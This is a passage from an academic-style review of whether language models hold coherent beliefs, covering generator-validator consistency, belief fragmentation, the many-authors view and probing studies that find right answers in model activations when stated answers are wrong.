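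A model may also have stored a fact but fail to retrieve it for a particular question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) examined facts that models failed to give when answering directly, and separated those the models had encoded from those they had not. Letting the models reason first recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts, but only 5% to 15% of the others. Reasoning could also help by deriving an answer afresh or by giving the model more chances to guess, but neither would obviously favor encoded facts so strongly. The gain was also larger for rare facts, which should be harder to retrieve. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

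### The generator and the validator

A language model can act as a generator, which produces an answer, or as a validator, which judges an answer it is shown. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with an example from ChatGPT in September 2023. ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15.

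Each model produced an answer and then judged it. Approving every answer would otherwise have earned a perfect score, so in some tasks the model was sometimes told to give a wrong answer, and in others it judged by choosing between two options in random order. This set chance at 50%. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, with 95.3% on trivia questions but only 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to reach a given total.

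These figures count two kinds of inconsistency. The generator may make an error that the validator correctly rejects, or the validator may reject a correct answer, as ChatGPT did when it answered "False" for a correct sum.

Li and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, only on cases where its own answer and verdict agreed. Its consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both its answers and its verdicts became more accurate. The training did not indicate which answers were correct, so much of the improvement probably came from information that the model used when answering but not when judging answers, or the reverse. Practice with the format may account for some of it.

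A difference in accuracy between the two uses is not itself a contradiction. People often recognize a name they couldn't recall, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws the same comparison for language models. A validator chooses between two words, whereas a generator has to get a whole sequence right. For many hard problems, checking a solution is also easier than finding one. *UQ* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their accuracy grows faster at checking answers to hard questions than at answering them.

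In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured agreement between the two uses in ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran 3,951 tests on 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. In each test, a model produced something meant to meet a condition, then judged whether it did. The scores below are averages for eight of the twelve kinds of test, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

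| What the model produced and then judged | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Wrong attributes of a concept | 0.91 |
| A valid example | 0.89 |
| True attributes | 0.78 |
| An invalid example | 0.67 |
| A right answer with a right explanation | 0.66 |
| A list of true examples | 0.60 |
| A right answer with a wrong explanation | 0.58 |
| A right answer with an incomplete explanation | −0.08 |

The models' answers were mostly consistent with their own examples and attributes, but their judgments of incomplete explanations agreed with their own instructions no better than chance. Scores on the same test also varied widely between models. For example, when models had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer it, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because when Mancoridis and Hitzig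 repeated 200 tests five times each, 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result for that test.

Some of these disagreements may come from vague conditions. Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line of a soccer pitch as an example of something clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that it was all three. It is debatable whether people frequently observe a six-yard line, so the model may have applied a looser standard when writing the list than when judging it. Conversely, a model that tends to approve whatever it sees would look consistent on tests such as the one for valid examples. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from agreement about the concept.

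High agreement did not make the models safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared agreement with how often the models repeated medical errors that physicians had confirmed. At equal accuracy on a standard medical test, perfect agreement was associated with roughly three times the odds of repeating an error, compared with chance agreement. Within a single model, however, they found no tendency to repeat more errors on the concepts with the highest agreement. We would expect that tendency under the obvious explanation, which is that a tightly coupled model fails to catch its mistakes because both uses draw on the same wrong representation. The result therefore rests on differences among ten models, which may differ in many other ways.

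### Correcting for how often people say something

The validators discussed so far answer yes or no. Researchers also compare probabilities, to test whether the answers a model is likely to produce are the ones it rates as correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfectly coherent speaker would fail a simple version of this comparison. The speaker should accept both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but will say "heart attack" far more often. The probability of producing an answer depends both on whether it is correct and on how often people say it.

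They derive a correction by imagining an agent that may be unsure which answers to a question are right. To answer, it picks one possible set of right answers, in proportion to its confidence in that set, and then says one of them. It never gives as right an answer that is outside the set. For any answer y, let V be the agent's probability that y is right, G the probability that it says y when asked for a right answer, and W the probability that it says y when asked for a wrong one. Then

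G = V × s

W = (1 − V) × t

Here s is how likely the agent is to choose y from among the right answers, given that y is one of them, and t is how likely it is to choose y from among the wrong answers, given that y is one of those. Dividing the first equation by the second and taking logarithms gives

log(V / (1 − V)) = log G − log W + log(t / s).

The left side is the validator's score. If the agent is equally ready to say a word as a right answer and as a wrong one, t equals s and the last term disappears. The corrected generator score is then log G − log W, the log probability of y when the agent is asked for a right answer minus its log probability when the agent is asked for a wrong one.

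The main example is the question "What's an example of a noble gas?" Helium and oganesson are both correct, but hardly anyone mentions oganesson. The table below uses invented numbers, with hydrogen as a common wrong answer and s equal to t.

| Answer | V | s and t | G | log G | W | log G − log W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.396 | −0.9 | 0.004 | 4.6 |
| Oganesson | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | −6.9 | 0.00001 | 4.6 |
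| Hydrogen | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | −5.1 | 0.294 | −3.9 |

The raw score, log G, suggests that the agent prefers hydrogen to oganesson, which contradicts the agent's own verdicts. The corrected score is the same for the two noble gases and much lower for hydrogen.

The assumption that s equals t is doubtful. There are only seven noble gases and many things that aren't, so any particular word should be more likely as a right answer than as a wrong one. If the ratio of s to t is the same for every answer to a question, all the scores shift by the same amount and their order doesn't change. The order can change if the ratio varies between answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues say they can't easily measure the ratio.

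They first applied the correction to models they had not retrained, using fixed sets of right and wrong answers. They also tried a simpler version that subtracts the answer's log probability when no question is given. The percentages below are the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The numbers in parentheses are correlations with the validator's scores.

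| Task | Raw score | Minus log W | Minus log probability with no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 57.5% (0.16) | 64.5% (0.25) | 81.0% (0.44) |
| Writing Python code | 65.7% (0.34) | 71.1% (0.39) | 72.9% (0.22) |
| Naming examples of a category | 66.9% (0.32) | 81.2% (0.48) | 77.7% (0.50) |

Both corrections narrowed the gap between the two uses of the model without changing the model, with one exception, for code. The part of the gap they removed therefore came from how researchers had scored the generator.

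Rodriguez and colleagues then trained models so that the corrected score ranked answers in the same order as the validator. On code, the chance that Gemma-4-31B ranked a right answer above a wrong one rose from 72.9% to 94.2%, and the correlation with the validator rose from 0.22 to 0.76. The same training without the correction reached 87.9% and 0.60, so the correction accounted for only part of the gain. On instructions, the same measures for Gemma-2-9B rose from 78.2% to 85.1% and from 0.36 to 0.63. On the task of naming examples, an older method without the correction did about as well. The validators did not get worse. The training also used some answers labelled right or wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues did not test whether the models' most likely answers improved.

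### Which contradictions remain

The correction removes apparent conflicts between a low probability and a favorable verdict. In the code test, for example, Rodriguez and colleagues capitalized the variable names in correct programs, which made the programs unusual but still correct. A model can therefore consistently give such a program a low probability and label it correct.

Answering both "yes" and "no" to the same proposition is still a contradiction. "15" is the most natural answer to "what is 7+8?", so the rarity of a word can't explain why ChatGPT then answered "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. If a model gives a 90% probability to there being exactly one bird and also 90% to there being exactly two, no adjustment for word frequency will make those probabilities consistent.

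An uncertain agent whose probabilities are consistent can still contradict itself if it picks its answers at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance of one bird in a picture and a 40% chance of two. It will sometimes answer "2" to "How many birds are there?" and then "no" to "Are there 2 birds?" We can check whether random sampling explains a contradiction by taking the most probable answer to each question, or by asking each question repeatedly.

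The difference between producing and judging answers explains only part of the original bird example. It might explain why the model answered "1" and then "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" But the model also answered "no" to "Are there any birds?", another yes/no question about the same photograph. To explain the two yes/no answers, someone who favors weak coupling has to find a failure that can occur between questions in the same format, such as the limited connection between the counting module and the classifier.

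### When a recalled rule looks like competence

The competence argument also has to explain a model's successes, and a good answer in one format may come from something much narrower than the capacity it suggests. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Assertion and Belief* using Moore's paradox. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies that you believe it.

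They gave 12 models such sentences from a fictional speaker, Robin, and asked whether what she says makes sense. The models generally rated the sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones and more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences mostly made little difference. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the whole sentence more often, by 40 points when they answered immediately and by 53 when they reasoned first. By the usual standards this looks like competence, since the judgments mostly stay the same when the wording changes and depend on what the speaker is doing.

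Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the judgments came from reasoning about what a speaker would say. They described 12 situations, each specifying the facts, Robin's evidence and her beliefs, and asked each model to rate how likely she was to say various sentences. They also gave the model a sentence and asked it to rate how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should consider only situations in which they think the speaker would say the sentence.

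The two sets of ratings did not match for most of the models. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. For example, she has seen the safety reports for a glass skywalk but still expects it to give way. Most of the models rated her as likely to say that the skywalk isn't safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence, the same models accepted that someone in Robin's situation might have said it.

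The models' written reasoning suggests another source for their good judgments. When the sentence came without a context, 70% of the reasoning traces named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and concluded from that rule that the sentence makes no sense. None of the traces derived what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Such traces may not reflect the computation that produced the answer, and Zheng and colleagues treat them only as further behavior. But a remembered rule would be enough to produce the good judgments, and it wouldn't help a model predict what Robin would say.

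Extra reasoning moved the models' two sets of ratings further apart. Of the situations in which a model had ruled out Robin saying the sentence, it accepted between 2% and 34% when interpreting the sentence, depending on the model family, if it answered immediately. With reasoning, the share rose in every family, and the range was 27% to 58%. Someone who favors weak coupling can object that a mismatch between two sets of ratings is just another difference between two routes. But if the models understood assertion and merely failed to express it in quick answers, reasoning should have brought the ratings closer together, as it did with GPT-5.4's answers about people in a line.

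## The case that a model holds many partial pictures or speaks for many authors

Both accounts so far assume that a model has either one coherent picture of the world or none. People don't fit either description very well, since someone can hold contradictory beliefs for years, act sensibly on each and never notice the conflict. A language model might be like such a person, with several partial pictures that it uses for different questions. Or it might be like a library, whose books contradict each other because different people wrote them. These two ideas predict different contradictions, so they need separate treatment.

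### A street, a railroad and the compass

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis used his own mistake as an example. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs therefore put the street and the railroad at least 50 degrees apart, so the three can't all be true.

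Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments. One contained his belief about the direction of the street, another contained his belief about the direction of the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. Different situations brought different fragments into use, and he never used them all at once. When he put them together, he decided instead that both ran northeast-southwest.

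On this account, a person believes something if at least one fragment of their beliefs contains it. Lewis therefore believed each of the three sentences, but not all three joined by "and". Likewise, a conclusion from a single premise belongs to the same fragment as the premise, but a conclusion from two premises may belong to no fragment if the premises come from different ones.

Most of the implied questions of 2019 need only one premise. A fragment that contains exactly one bird also rules out two. So Lewis's account can explain why a model answers "1" and then "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" only if the second question brings a different fragment into use. An inference from two premises can fail even when both fragments are correct. A model might classify vipers as vertebrates in one fragment and have the rule that vertebrates have brains in another, and so never conclude that a viper has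 a brain.

### Information for one task and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man, Jack, who rarely sees his neighbor, Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. His memory is like a phone book, where it is easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of what someone knows must include the conditions under which they can use it, and they list these in an "access table".

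Another of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police lineups, but just as confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. Saying that she is confused, or that she believes both things, isn't enough, because a witness who did the reverse would fit the same description.

We can write an access table for a model that answers "red" to "What colour is the rose?" and "no" to "Is the rose red?"

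| Question | What the model can use, if it is like Jack | What it can use, if it is like the witness |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the rose?" | The rose is red | The rose is red |
| "Is the rose red?" | Nothing about the colour | The rose is pink |

A model like Jack has to guess the second answer, so it should answer "no" by default, whatever colour the rose is. A model like the witness has a second picture, which happens to be wrong, so its answer should change with the photograph, and it should answer "yes" to "Is the rose pink?"

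The model that researchers trained to count coloured blocks looks more like Jack. It could list the number of blocks of each colour, but it made poor use of those numbers when the question was which colour was most common. (Models that learn a fact in one direction and can't give it in the other are an even closer match.)

Jack's case is also compatible with weak coupling, since he may have a single memory that he fails to retrieve when asked some questions. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the mechanism open. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that divided beliefs and limited processing of what one believes are different explanations of such failures. The witness's contradiction is harder to explain by weak coupling. Each of her answers draws on a definite picture, so a better connection between pictures and answers would not remove the contradiction.

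*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) hypothesizes that a language model's beliefs, where it has any, come from many internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. The paper proposes fitting several probes to a group of related claims and measuring how well the probes agree. If they disagree badly, the model may have no belief about those claims, or the probes may have missed the heuristics that matter.

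### A model of many authors

The second idea is that contradictory answers may accurately reflect the views of different people, because a language model learns to predict text by people who disagree with each other.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without information about who wrote each one.

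The network's own articles mostly looked like the work of individual authors. About 31% of the articles fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token (a word or symbol) of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time, so the state that the probe read also influenced what the network wrote.

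This network contradicts itself from one article to the next, but it has learned which statements belong together. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on conflicting authors to have its own belief about any statement, and that only the authors it simulates have beliefs. He makes this point about the work of Hase and colleagues, who had tried to make whole models' beliefs more consistent.

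Larger models also respond to cues about whose view to give. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a demonstration of a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect.

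He also discusses TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave facts about the test questions, so the model must already have had information that it used for one speaker and not for another. It still got 42% of the questions wrong when answering as Professor Smith.

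Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, treat a chat assistant as a role of this kind. They argue that the underlying model keeps a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation continues, rather than settling on one in advance. They compare this to the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model can give answers that fit its earlier ones and name an object only at the end. If the user regenerates that last response, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

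In that game the model's answers are all consistent with each other, even though they aren't based on a single object. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "implicit inconsistency" for a related case, in which the model's most likely object changes during the game while its answers stay consistent.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest regenerating answers as a general test. The answers should vary if the model is making something up, and stay the same if it is playing an honest character with outdated information, such as one who thinks France are still the football world champions. But an answer can stay the same when regenerated and still depend on context. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Its accuracy on them fell to 33.8% when the researchers added interfering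 context. Both ideas can explain the drop, because new context could change which fragment the model uses or which speaker it imitates.

### Whether coherence is the right demand

Contradictory answers may not be a fault if they faithfully reflect authors who contradict each other. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs must misrepresent it. In the first stage of training, a language model learns from text, which contains many contradictions. A model that has learned this text well should reproduce them, so requiring it to be logically coherent would make it worse at what it was trained to do.

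Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument only for models that have had no further training. Developers usually then reward a model for truthful answers, among other things. Contradictory answers can't all be true, so a model whose job includes giving true answers should avoid them. Training on text that developers chose for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that this reply is weaker because human raters reward what they believe to be true.

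Current models have had both kinds of training, so it is hard to tell whether a contradiction is a failure of coherence or a success at learning the training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate the two cases by training new models on text with a controlled amount of contradiction. They report that in related experiments, a model's probabilities seemed to follow the amount of contradiction in its training text.

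Disagreement between authors also excuses less than it may seem to. Suppose that 60% of authors say that a claim p is true and 40% say that it is false. If a model copies this mix, random sampling can again produce contradictory answers, but the probabilities of "yes" to "Is p true?" and "yes" to "Is p false?" are 60% and 40%, which add up to 100%. This holds for any mix of coherent authors. If author k has a share w_k of the mix and gives p the probability P_k(p), then

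P(p) + P(not p) = Σ w_k [P_k(p) + P_k(not p)] = Σ w_k = 1.

The probabilities of the two "yes" answers don't add up to 100% if the wording of the question changes the mix of authors. Suppose that "Is p false?" is typical of doubters' writing and raises their share to 70%. The probabilities are then 60% and 70%, or 130% in total. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model trained on very contradictory text could give both a claim and its negation a probability above 50%. By this arithmetic, that can happen only if the mix shifts or some authors contradict themselves, as the O-types do.

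### What each idea predicts about the birds

If a model holds many partial pictures, its answers should be coherent within one type of question or task but contradict each other between types. If it speaks for many authors, the contradictions should follow cues about who is speaking.

| What the researcher does | Fragmentation | Many authors |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the form of the question but not the speaker | Answers may conflict | Answers should agree |
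| Changes the speaker but not the question | Answers should mostly stay the same | Answers may conflict |
| Asks both questions in one conversation | Answers may still conflict | Answers should agree, unless the speaker is an O-type |

The language of a question is one cue about the speaker. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes models that answered the same question differently in different languages. If speakers of those languages use a word differently, each answer could be faithful to its speakers' usage, and a model could defend both. But when the researchers pointed out the contradictions, none of the models stood by its answers, and ChatGPT and Claude corrected theirs differently in different exchanges. This suggests that the models had no consistent way of choosing whose usage to follow.

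The many-authors idea doesn't easily explain the bird example. Two people looking at a clear photograph of one bird don't disagree about how many birds are in it, so "1" and "yes, there are 2" can't each be faithful to a different author. The question "Are there 2 birds?" also contains almost no information about the speaker. A model might answer "yes" because people who ask whether there are two birds have usually seen two, but that would be a surface correlation unrelated to disagreement between authors.

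Fragmentation easily explains "1" and "yes". The model can use a picture with one bird for questions that ask for a number, and a picture with two birds for yes/no questions. The model's "no" to "Are there any birds?" is harder to explain, because it would require a third picture, with no birds, making three pictures for just four answers.

### How many fragments are too many

With enough fragments, we could explain any set of answers. Norby raises this objection to fragmented accounts of human belief in *Against fragmentation*. The theory's basic rule is that someone who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But Norby can find no meaning for "active" except that the fragment is guiding what the person does. The rule then amounts to saying that people act as if p is true when they act as if p is true. We could add when people actually recall things,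 such as after a recent reminder, but then we could predict what they do from those conditions without the fragments.

Norby also considers a weaker rule, that someone who believes p will act as if p is true in some circumstances. But someone who refers to "the man with the gold tooth" just to keep a conversation going also acts this way, while knowing that the tooth isn't gold. A language model playing a conspiracy theorist also acts as if the conspiracy is real in some circumstances.

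Elga and Rayo agree that an access table with a separate row for every situation would be a mere list. They want rows fine enough to capture what a person does, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. Egan (2021) defends fragmentation in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, but counts how to construct such models as one of its unsolved problems.

The fragments have to be few for the theory to rule anything out. Suppose we ask 20 different yes/no questions about the number of birds in a photograph, which may be anything from zero to ten. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of answers. A model with a single picture can give at most 11 of them, one for each number of birds. If it has two fragments, and a given question always draws on the same fragment, it can give at most 11 × 11 = 121. Three fragments allow at most 1,331. With a separate fragment for each question, every set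 is possible.

The fragments must also be stable, because the limit of 121 holds only if we decide which fragment each question uses before we see the answers. A researcher could work out which questions use which fragments from one set of photographs, then test the result on another. With a neural network, she could also change an internal representation and record which answers change with it. That would give "active" a meaning that doesn't depend on the answers we are trying to explain, which would answer Norby's main objection.

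Some evidence suggests that the relations among a model's beliefs are stable enough to support predictions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a belief holds up across related beliefs in 12 models. The typical score was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. When a user repeatedly challenged beliefs that a model held with equal confidence, those with lower scores changed more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

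The evidence that the fragments are few is weaker. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven leading models on the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability must equal the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. The models' persistent failures were specific to individual items, but a few large fragments should produce failures across whole families of questions.

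Answers that seem to come from separate partial pictures may also come from a single one. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers models that, for example, give an event a 60% probability but reject a bet on it at 2:1 odds. Such conflicts are much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker ones, the model could sometimes have had one internal estimate and converted it to a different numerical scale for each type of question. Those cases favor weak coupling, since both answers come from the same estimate.

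## Whether the right answer is represented inside when the stated answer is wrong

When a model says that a photograph of one bird shows two birds, weak coupling predicts that a probe will usually still find "one" in the model's activations, and surface correlation predicts that it usually won't.

A network can contain the information that determines an answer without having worked out the answer. The pixels of a photograph determine how many birds are in it, but a camera that stores them hasn't counted the birds. A successful probe is therefore better evidence for weak coupling if changing what it reads also changes the model's answer.

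### Asking a model and probing it

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of the two methods. They had the language models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both small and old by current standards, choose between two answers to each question. They also trained a linear probe to classify an answer as right or wrong from the last layer's state after the model had read the question and that answer. For the question "Is Sting a police officer?", the model gave a high probability to "yes", perhaps because Sting sang in a band called the Police, but the probe's answer was "no".

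| Test | GPT-2 XL, asked | GPT-2 XL, probed | GPT-J, asked | GPT-J, probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probe did better than the models' stated answers in every comparison, and by more than 20 points for GPT-J on CREAK. GPT-J's stated answers scored 50.4% there, about the same as guessing, which suggests that it couldn't handle the question format. The gap may therefore be weaker evidence for weak coupling than its size implies. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each test and think better ones probably exist, especially for CREAK.

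The probe had also been trained on labelled examples of the task, while the model had seen none. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers and then asked it directly, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. Training on the task could therefore account for much of the probe's advantage.

They sorted the disagreements into three kinds. In "confabulation", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe's prediction is uncertain. In "deception", the model also gives a confident wrong answer, but the probe predicts the right one with high confidence. They took the word "deception" from earlier studies and don't mean that the model intends to mislead anyone. In "heterogeneity", the model is more accurate on some questions and the probe on others.

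Only "deception" clearly fits the idea that the model represents the right answer but states a different one. In confabulation, the activations indicate uncertainty, but uncertainty about a wrong answer doesn't show that the model represents the right one. On BoolQ and SciQ, confident contradictions between the probe and the stated answer were rare, and the stated answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

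Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probe's success to better calibration, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. They find that most disagreements between the probe and the model's stated answers arise because the two reach answers in different ways, and they find little evidence that the model withheld an answer it knew.

Averaging the probe's probabilities with those behind the stated answers, using weights chosen on separate examples, raised GPT-J's accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, higher than either method alone. The stated answers must draw on some information that the probe missed, because a less accurate version of the same information shouldn't have helped. This fits a model with several partial pictures of the world. A more powerful probe might have found the missing information too, since these probes could only read what the model encodes linearly.

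### Right answers that a model never gives

A probe that judges one statement at a time may succeed just by detecting that the model is unsure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set a harder test by comparing many answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

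K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

The result depends on where the scores come from. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of producing the answer or of calling the answer correct when asked. An internal score can use the model's activations, and Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on them to produce one. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with the internal score than with any external one.

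Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
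| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probe ranks all eight correctly, although the model would answer "BMW" about three times in four.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these answers are hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The internal K was higher than the best external K for every model and type of question, by an average of 40%. At that average, an external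 K of 0.5 would correspond to an internal K of 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama-3-8B.

The best external score was always the model's own judgment of an answer. The gap between generator and validator therefore explains part of the difference between what these models output and what a probe can detect, and the 40% is the difference that remains after accounting for that gap.

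In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure fell to 7.2% when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Surface correlation doesn't easily explain these cases, but they make up only about one in six (9/56) of the questions where every sampled answer was wrong. In the rest, the model may have had partial knowledge or none.

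The probe can also rank an answer first while giving it a probability below one half. In the Volvo example, it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so it would have classified each answer on its own as probably wrong. A probe that favored answers sharing a word with the question would have ranked them correctly too. It would help to add a real but wrong company that the model had never produced and see how often the probe ranked it first.

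A model that could use its hidden knowledge would answer better, but not perfectly. The three models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

### Counting objects

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to the bird example. They showed four small vision-language models pictures of one to nine objects on a white background and asked how many there were. They trained some probes to predict the true count and others to predict the count the model would give.

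The published accuracies average 54% across the four models and four sets of pictures. All but the simplest type of probe scored above 80% on the true count, using a measure that should be close to accuracy here because each count was equally common. Even if the probes were right every time the models were, they must also have been right in more than half of the cases the models got wrong. The probes for the true count also performed best in earlier layers than the probes for the stated count did, as weak coupling predicts.

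The two sets of probes relied on partly different directions in the activations, meaning that they combined the same numbers using different weights. For the nonlinear probes, the directions had almost nothing in common. So the true count and the model's answer are best predicted from different parts of the activations.

These pictures may have made the probes' task too easy. All the objects had a fixed size, so more objects covered more of the white background, and a probe could have read the count from the covered area, much as it could from a camera's pixels.

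El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained probes to detect when a model had miscounted. When a probe flagged an error, they told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. In the best case, InternVL2-4B's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 50.2%. But telling a model that it is wrong also helps it by ruling out one count. If the probe never erred and the model then guessed at random among the other eight counts, its accuracy would rise by about 8 points. InternVL2-4B gained almost twice that, so it probably had some information about the right count. The smaller InternVL2-1B gained 5.3 points on the same pictures, less than the 9 points it would have gained by guessing.

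### Between the picture and the answer

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) used a trained probe in only one of their tests. In a typical task, one picture has a marked point, a second has four points labelled A to D, and the question is which of them matches the marked point. An image encoder turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and Fu and colleagues chose the labelled point whose numbers were most similar to those of the marked point. They then gave the same task to a vision-language model built on the same encoder, with and without the pictures. The results below are for the encoder DINOv2.

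| Task | Encoder alone | Vision-language model | The same model with a blank picture | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in a scene seen in other light or from another angle | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 25% |
| Match a part of one object to the same part of another | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 25% |
| Choose the painting in the same style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 50% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 50% |

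(The last task was the one that needed training for the encoder.)

Fu and colleagues could still match points well using the picture's features after they left the encoder and passed through the language model's layers, though in some cases accuracy fell sharply in the last layer. Adjusting the prompt hardly helped. With the same number of adjustable parameters, training the language model on 5,000 examples helped more on most tasks than training the encoder or the layer connecting the two.

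These results partly support both views. The information needed for the right answer was present throughout the network, as weak coupling requires. But the models chose each of A, B, C and D about as often with a blank picture as with a real one, so their answers seem to have come largely from the language model's biases, which are a surface correlation.

These models contained the features of all five points, but Fu and colleagues did the comparison. The models themselves may never have computed that, say, C was the match, so it would be too strong to say that they represented the right answer.

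*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that the deeper layers of vision-language models often attend to the relevant part of a picture even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting that part improved accuracy in four families of models without any training. Many answers require attention to the right place, but a model can attend to it and still misidentify what is there.

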